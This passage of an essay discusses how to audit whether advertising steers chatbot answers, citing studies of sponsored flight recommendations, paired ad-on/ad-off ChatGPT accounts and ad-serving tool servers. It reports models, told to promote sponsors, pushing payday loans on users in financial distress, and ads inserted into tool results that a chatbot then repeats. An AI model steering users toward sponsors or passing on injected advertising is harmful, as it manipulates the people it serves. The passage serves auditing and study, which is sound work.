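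Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated parts of the study on twelve models. The ten with openly available parameters recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the researchers told all twelve to promote payday lenders and a user described financial distress, the answers mentioned such loans in 1,158 of 1,200 trials. The researchers counted these answers with a keyword search, which also picks up warnings against a lender. They checked 30 replies and estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted in this way. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if it contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The rate of mentions would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

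In the flight test, when users first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. This defence worked where the model had a cheaper flight to list, and it is less likely to help a person in distress who has been offered only bad loans.

Maier and colleagues also found that such audits are easy to get wrong. They used a second model to classify the answers, and in an early attempt it ran out of space before classifying them. That attempt measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%. An auditor who stopped there would have cleared the models, which is a good reason to publish the code and full answers along with the rates.

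### Testing whether ads influence answers

Since people rarely notice steering, users' impressions are not enough to test OpenAI's promise. Researchers can already study the ads themselves. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees them. The answers are harder to study, but OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, which allows a useful comparison between answers with ads on and off.

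Researchers could open free ChatGPT accounts, turn ads off for a random half, and ask both halves the same shopping questions. If ChatGPT named an advertiser's brand in 20% of answers without ads and 22% with them, detecting the difference would take about 6,500 answers from each half, which is feasible if OpenAI doesn't block the accounts. Ordinary capability tests would be a poor substitute, because ads may barely change the scores. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of chatbots with personalised ads in their answers, found that adding the ads lowered scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

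The paired accounts would show whether switching ads on changes the answers. They would miss any influence that came through training, because both accounts in a pair use the same model. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one whose answers led to more ad clicks. Advertising would then have shaped the answers all users get, even though no advertiser had paid for an answer and the ad system was still separate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI's account of its separate services, models and code doesn't answer that question, because it describes how the ads run, not how the company chooses between models. A regulator could ask OpenAI whether it uses ad revenue or ad clicks in any reward signal or launch metric, and check the reply against the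 company's experiment records.

Some newer formats are not covered by the promise or make it harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which let people talk to a business's own chatbot after clicking an ad. OpenAI began testing them in September 2026. People may lose track of which answers come from ChatGPT and which from the business. Ads can also reach a model through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that insert ads into the results they return to models, so a chatbot could repeat advertising that its maker never sold.

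*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes a design that would make such influence easier to trace. The chatbot would fetch ads separately from its search for information, and the system could analyse how the ads had affected the answer. If the company kept both the ads and the search results, an auditor could regenerate the answer without the ads and compare the two versions. The auditor would need to repeat this many times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question even when it is given the same material.
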